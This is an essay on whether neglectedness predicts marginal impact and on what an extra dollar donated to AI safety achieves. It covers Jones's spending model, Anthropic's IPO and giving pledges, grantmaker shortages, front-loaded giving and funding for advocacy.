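A donor who prefers neglected problems is assuming that a lack of money tells her little about how good a problem is to work on. The model in *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* shows what happens when that is false. It assumes logarithmic returns and gives the good done in a cause as

good = (p + u)·ln(r),

where r is the money that other people spend on it, p is its importance and tractability as the donor sees them, and u is the part she cannot see. The next dollar does (p + u)/r units of good.

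If the other funders choose at random, u is zero on average, so of two causes with the same p, the one with half as much money offers twice as much value per dollar in expectation. But if the others can see u, share the donor's values and spend rationally, they will move money until (p + u)/r is equal in every cause they fund. Among those causes, she can't infer anything about marginal value from neglect. Causes with no money are worse than the rest, because informed people have considered them and chosen not to fund them.

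Real funders fall in between. Suppose two causes look equally good, but one receives $100 million a year and the other $10 million. At face value, the next dollar does ten times as much in the smaller one. If a donor thinks there is an even chance that others avoid it because they know it is only a tenth as promising, the expected advantage falls to 5.5 times. She should still choose the smaller cause, but with less confidence, and a moderate difference in cost or her own skills could now reverse the decision.

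In 80,000 Hours' formula, this correction belongs under solvability, because neglected problems tend to be harder. When the post appeared, the organisation's solvability scores barely differed across problems, so neglectedness in effect kept its full weight.

Some critics want to give neglectedness much less weight. *Neglectedness is overrated* argues that effective altruists often treat a cause's high profile as a reason to avoid it, when they should be supporting mainstream social movements more actively. An old 80,000 Hours profile of climate change did list the US government's spending of roughly $8 billion a year as an argument against working on the problem. Total spending does not show how fast returns are falling, and some spending makes later spending more useful, as when research on HIV drugs lowered the cost of treating a patient. But the past victories of large movements are evidence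 of their total value. Someone who cites them as a reason to join still has to show what one more supporter would add. Otherwise she is confusing total value with marginal value, like a household paying as much for extra water as for its first unit.

A problem can also have so little funding that a newcomer can't be useful. When Saulius Simcikas looked into baitfish, fish stocking and rodents fed to pet snakes, he at first thought it was an advantage that seemingly nobody was working on them. *A cause can be too neglected* lists the disadvantages of being first: there is no existing knowledge to build on, every employee is a beginner, and supporters have to be persuaded to care about something they have never heard of. Someone who wants to fund a suicide hotline, by contrast, can give to an organisation that already knows how to run one.

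Simcikas called this a minor argument that could be outweighed by the value of finding out whether a new cause is promising. A reader sensibly proposed changing the formula to estimate the effect of an investment of a given size instead of one extra dollar, because set-up costs might use up a small grant but not a large one.

Neglect can still be a useful sign if we know the reason for it. Like 80,000 Hours, *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* recommends looking for causes that other people underrate because of their values. In the model, a funding shortage predicted from a difference in values is as good a guide as neglect would be if everybody else gave at random.

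That result holds only if the difference in values does not affect how well the work would go, but it often does. People who do not care about insects will not fund work to help them, and they also will not vote for it, volunteer for it or change what they buy, which makes the work harder as well as rarer. A shortage with an administrative cause, such as the Congo's shortage of nets, is a better sign that more money would help, because many of the people who could help already want the work done.

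## What the next dollar for AI safety achieves

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. People who argue about its funding often confuse how much society should spend in total with what one more donated dollar achieves now. Even if the field's budget is far below ideal, another dollar could achieve little this year, because money achieves nothing until somebody finds people to do the work.

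### How much society should spend

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, estimated the total. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. At that value, escaping a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head, which is about $85,000. Jones gave no weight to future generations in his main estimates. He derived a formula for s, the best share of GDP to spend:

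s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V

η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, δ is the risk itself, and V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. The formula applies the equal-margin rule to a whole society's choice between safety and ordinary consumption. If η is 0.01, δ is 1 percent and V is 180, then s is about 1.8 percent.

Jones also built a fuller model, in which the baseline assumption is that AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone at the end of a ten-year period. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the optimal spending is 15.8 percent of GDP every year. Across 10 million simulations with other assumptions, the average was 8.1 percent, and about two thirds of the runs gave at least 1 percent. A third gave zero,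 because the risk was very small or spending could do little to reduce it.

These figures look about ten times too high. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 a person. In the baseline, that spending lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent, a reduction worth only $33,000 a person at $10 million a life. Jones measures the value of life in single years of consumption but the spending as a share of a ten-year period, so he appears to undercount the cost tenfold. With that corrected, the short formula gives 0.18 percent of GDP, or roughly $50 billion a year for the United States. The fuller model gives zero in its baseline, but a positive share if the risk is 5 percent, the lower of two median estimates that Jones cites from a survey of AI researchers.

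The two corrected answers differ because Jones assumed different returns in each. With a fixed η, returns are close to logarithmic, so the first billion dollars does far more good than the fiftieth. In the fuller model, the first billion does only slightly more good than the fiftieth. If the logarithmic version is right, and a society spends $1 billion a year when it should spend $50 billion, its next dollar buys about $50 worth of safety.

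In the EA Forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten), Impatient_Longtermist (2025) used Jones's results to estimate that the United States should spend at least $290 billion a year on AI safety. Even if that total were right, it would apply to a society with time to train researchers and build institutions. A donor with $10,000 to give this December needs to know which organisation could use the money to do something it otherwise could not.

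### Promises, projections and grants

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, listed its shares on 19 November 2026. At the offer price of $83 a share, it was worth about $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their equity, and many of its employees are sympathetic to effective altruism, so AI safety organisations expect some of the money to reach them.

In October, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued the founders' pledge at the share price in the company's latest private funding round. At the IPO's offer price, the pledge was worth $112 billion, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). The increase from nearly $80 billion came entirely from the share price. In its filing for the listing, Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable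 expressions" of intent, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026).

Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. This modelled projection covers all causes and depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares, according to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*.

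Actual grants are much smaller. Jake Mendel's recruiting post *three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (November 2025) gave figures for Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team, which funds research on making AI systems safe. His colleague Luke Muehlhauser's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (May 2026) gave an expected total for all the organisation's AI grants from Good Ventures, its largest funder.

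| Money | Amount | Status |
|---|---:|---|
| Technical safety grants by Coefficient Giving, 2024 | $40 million | Given |
| The same, 2025 | Over $140 million | Expected total in November 2025 |
| AI grants from Good Ventures through Coefficient Giving, 2026 | About $1 billion | Expected total in May 2026 |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | Anthropic has put in the shares but announced no timetable for grants |
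| Employees' pledged shares and the company's matching gifts | About $70 billion | Many employees cannot sell or give most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| Founders' pledges | $112 billion | Revocable; founders may have to hold most shares for up to a year |
| New American philanthropy from AI wealth | About $40 billion a year | Projection for all causes |

The fund and the employees' pledges are valued at the closing price on 23 November. Together they were worth $144 billion, $12 billion less than four days earlier.

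Much of this money may go to causes other than AI safety. Anthropic says its fund could support nonprofits, pay particular groups of people directly, or help workers affected by AI. Canelakes lists company commitments of $50 million to Bay Area nonprofits, $200 million for AI's effects on the labour market, and $150 million for a fellowship that places early-career workers at nonprofits. Anthropic has also given $40 million this year to Public First Action, a group that advocates for AI safeguards. Only that last gift clearly supports AI safety, and Canelakes counts it as policy spending, not charity.

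### Giving before the money arrives

A dollar may do more good if it is given before a large increase in donations than after. In December 2025 Jeff Kaufman (2025), in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, considered dipping into his savings for this reason, although he already gave away half his income. He imagined that other people would give his favourite charity $1 million that year and $10 million the next, and that he had $200,000 to give, either all at once or half in each year. Either way, his first $100,000 would bring the first year's total to $1.1 million. Giving the second $100,000 that year would raise the total by another 9 percent, while giving it the next year would add only 1 percent to the $10 million.

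With logarithmic returns in each year, the second $100,000 does almost nine times as much good if given early. That assumes the charity has equally good uses for money in both years. If it had ten times as many good projects in the second year, giving early would have no advantage. Kaufman, who runs a biosecurity programme, doubted that organisations could grow so fast. He thought the best early gifts would help them prepare to use the later money. Programmes like his benefit when donors accept the argument for giving early, but he was applying it to his own savings.

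One objection is that the equal-margin rule also applies across years, so a large funder who foresees a surge in donations should spend more before it and less afterwards. If Coefficient Giving and GiveWell had done this, the marginal value of a donation would not drop sharply from one year to the next. A tenfold rise in donations was also a lot to expect, because effective altruists would have had to go from giving roughly $900 million a year to giving $9 billion in 2026, or 3 percent of the $300 billion at which Kaufman valued Anthropic.

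Funders can even out the margins only if they foresee the money and can spend faster. Berger said in July 2026 that Coefficient Giving wanted to speed up because of these trends, but its staff were already struggling to assess enough grants. So the objection weakens Kaufman's argument without defeating it. The argument is strongest for a donor who knows an organisation that could use the money immediately, and weak for one who would give it to a large funder that cannot spend what it already has.

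Kaufman worried that the listing might take a long time. It came earlier than June 2027, the median date on the prediction market he consulted, but employees still can't access most of their shares until spring. A donor deciding whether to give this winter or next year therefore faces much the same choice as he did, with less doubt that the money exists. An earlier post, *it looks like there are some good funding opportunities*, had made a similar case by the end of 2024, and predicted that the most pressing gaps would probably be better covered in a couple of years. Funding has grown a great deal since, but some of the gaps have lasted because nobody had time to assess them.

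### Whether returns are diminishing

If returns were logarithmic, the next dollar for technical research would have been worth less than a third as much after Coefficient Giving's grants rose from $40 million to $140 million. But Mendel reported that the team had roughly tripled its staff and grants in a year and thought the distribution of impact per dollar had stayed about the same.

This is weak evidence. Mendel was trying to recruit people to the team, and the people judging the grants had also chosen them. He gave no measurements, and most grants less than a year old have had little time to produce results.

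Even if he is right, the report does not show the effect of money alone, because staff grew too. Suppose the good a team does is proportional to the square root of the product of money and staff. Tripling both triples the good, so impact per dollar stays the same. Tripling only the money raises the good by 73 percent, so impact per dollar falls by 42 percent. Money would then have steeply diminishing returns, but the team's record would not show them.

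Peter Favaloro, who also made technical safety grants there, had earlier been less optimistic. He agreed that a lack of staff had held the team back, but said the team was "somewhat surprised" to find so few excellent projects ready to start when it looked for opportunities it was missing. Both accounts could be true if good projects are rare until a grantmaker helps to create them. Mendel described a researcher who asked him for $10,000 of computing time. After several conversations, Mendel made a $1 million grant to the researcher and a colleague, who later founded a company that checks software by mathematical proof.

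### A shortage of people to give the money away

Only 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants full time, according to a rough estimate from March 2026. In late 2025, three of them handled all of Coefficient Giving's technical grants. Muehlhauser wrote that a new recruit would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that without that recruit the money would usually go unspent for another year.

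That doesn't make the recruit worth $30 million, because the money would still exist if nobody took the job. The recruit gets it spent sooner and perhaps on better projects. If a year's delay reduces a grant's value by a fifth, moving $30 million a year sooner is worth as much as $6 million of extra grants. The loss from delay could be much larger if AI advances quickly. Muehlhauser wrote that many employees of leading AI companies expected full automation of AI research within a year or two. One also has to subtract the value of the research or other work that the recruit would have done instead.

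The same shortage of evaluators lowers the value of a donated dollar. If a fund already has more money than its staff can place, an extra donation sits unspent until they can get to it. The more unspent money there is, the more good an extra evaluator can do by helping to place it. Someone with the right skills may therefore do far more good by taking one of these jobs than by donating a salary.

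Scott Alexander, a blogger who sometimes assesses grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, replied to Muehlhauser that he was not convinced. He named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million well: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. The fund takes on temporary evaluators who investigate for a month or two and then allocate millions of dollars. He asked why, if this works, Coefficient Giving can't do the same.

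Muehlhauser answered that some organisations with funding gaps were waiting for a review, and others had found new uses for money since their last grant. Some wanted a wider mix of funders. Others could do some good with more money, but not enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard for the next dollar. That last reason is ordinary diminishing returns, so more evaluators would help distribute some of the unspent money, but some would remain unspent until there were better projects.

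Another reader estimated that 1,400 people work on AI safety, or 28 for each evaluator, and thought an evaluator should be able to handle more, since many grants are renewals. A Coefficient Giving employee replied that much of the job is finding founders for organisations that do not exist yet, so the number of people already in the field is a poor guide to the workload. Several readers also doubted that an employer that rejects so many applicants can be short of them. Muehlhauser said that some recent graduates had done the job well, but the organisation needed more experienced managers before it could hire many more of them.

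*Grantmaking for AI safety*, a career guide from 80,000 Hours, also says that new money might take years to spend. The guide discloses that Coefficient Giving is 80,000 Hours' main funder and used to employ the guide's author, so the guide is not an independent check on the claim. Alexander's five organisations are better evidence, because a donor can ask them what they would do with more money.

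### Where outside money goes further

The value of the next dollar also depends on who gives it. In October 2025 Coefficient Giving wrote that it could typically point outside donors to grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal spending on AI safety. It gave three reasons: more funders would make a stronger coalition, they could support groups that Good Ventures is not well placed to support, and total funding was too low. Only the second directly explains why a dollar from another donor would achieve more than one from Good Ventures. Good Ventures limits what it will fund, so it leaves some good projects without money, much as the Global Fund's rules left a gap in the Congo.

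Coefficient Giving advises outside donors and manages funds for them, so it gains when they accept the estimate. The estimate also predates Anthropic's listing, and a gap this large might not last. Suppose the projects that Good Ventures avoids receive $50 million a year, and the next dollar they receive does four times as much good as the next dollar Good Ventures gives elsewhere. If returns are logarithmic, another $150 million a year would close the gap. That is about a thousandth of the $144 billion in Anthropic's fund and its employees' pledges and matching gifts.

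Some donors think the best of these neglected projects are in politics. They argue that AI companies can ignore safety research that costs them money unless a law requires them to use it. The industry spent more than $100 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while the largest advocacy group for AI safety spent $310,000. American tax law partly explains the difference. Donors can deduct gifts to ordinary charities, which may do only a little lobbying, but not to groups that lobby without limit. Most private foundations also avoid those groups. For a rich donor, a $1 million gift to a research charity may cost about $660,000 after tax, so the fair comparison is with a $660,000 gift to an advocacy group.

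The difference in spending is a reason to look at advocacy, but it does not show what the next dollar would achieve there. Companies lobby about many things besides safety rules, and a slightly larger campaign may still not win a majority. Research can also produce workable measures for lawmakers to require. Some of the people who make the case for advocacy have a stake in it; one was setting up a service to advise donors in neglected areas of AI safety. Anthropic's $40 million for Public First Action is more than a hundred times what the largest safety group spent on lobbying in 2025, so figures from that year are a poor guide to how neglected advocacy is now.

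Campaigns that could hurt AI companies may stay short of money for longer. The AI news site Transformer suggested in March 2026 that groups such as PauseAI and MIRI, which want to halt or slow AI development, would probably receive little from the sale of Anthropic's shares (*Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*). Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing her group money to serve Anthropic's interests. Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Good Ventures with his wife, Cari Tuna, was an early investor in Anthropic, but in 2025 the couple moved their stake to a nonprofit so that they would not profit personally. Transformer also has an interest in the matter, because Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

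METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, does not accept money from AI companies or their executives, or from people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. It told Transformer that it had also turned down other donations to protect its impartiality. If most of the new money for AI safety comes from Anthropic shareholders, METR may have to refuse much of it. A donor with no stake in an AI company would then be more useful to METR than a much richer one whose money it cannot take.
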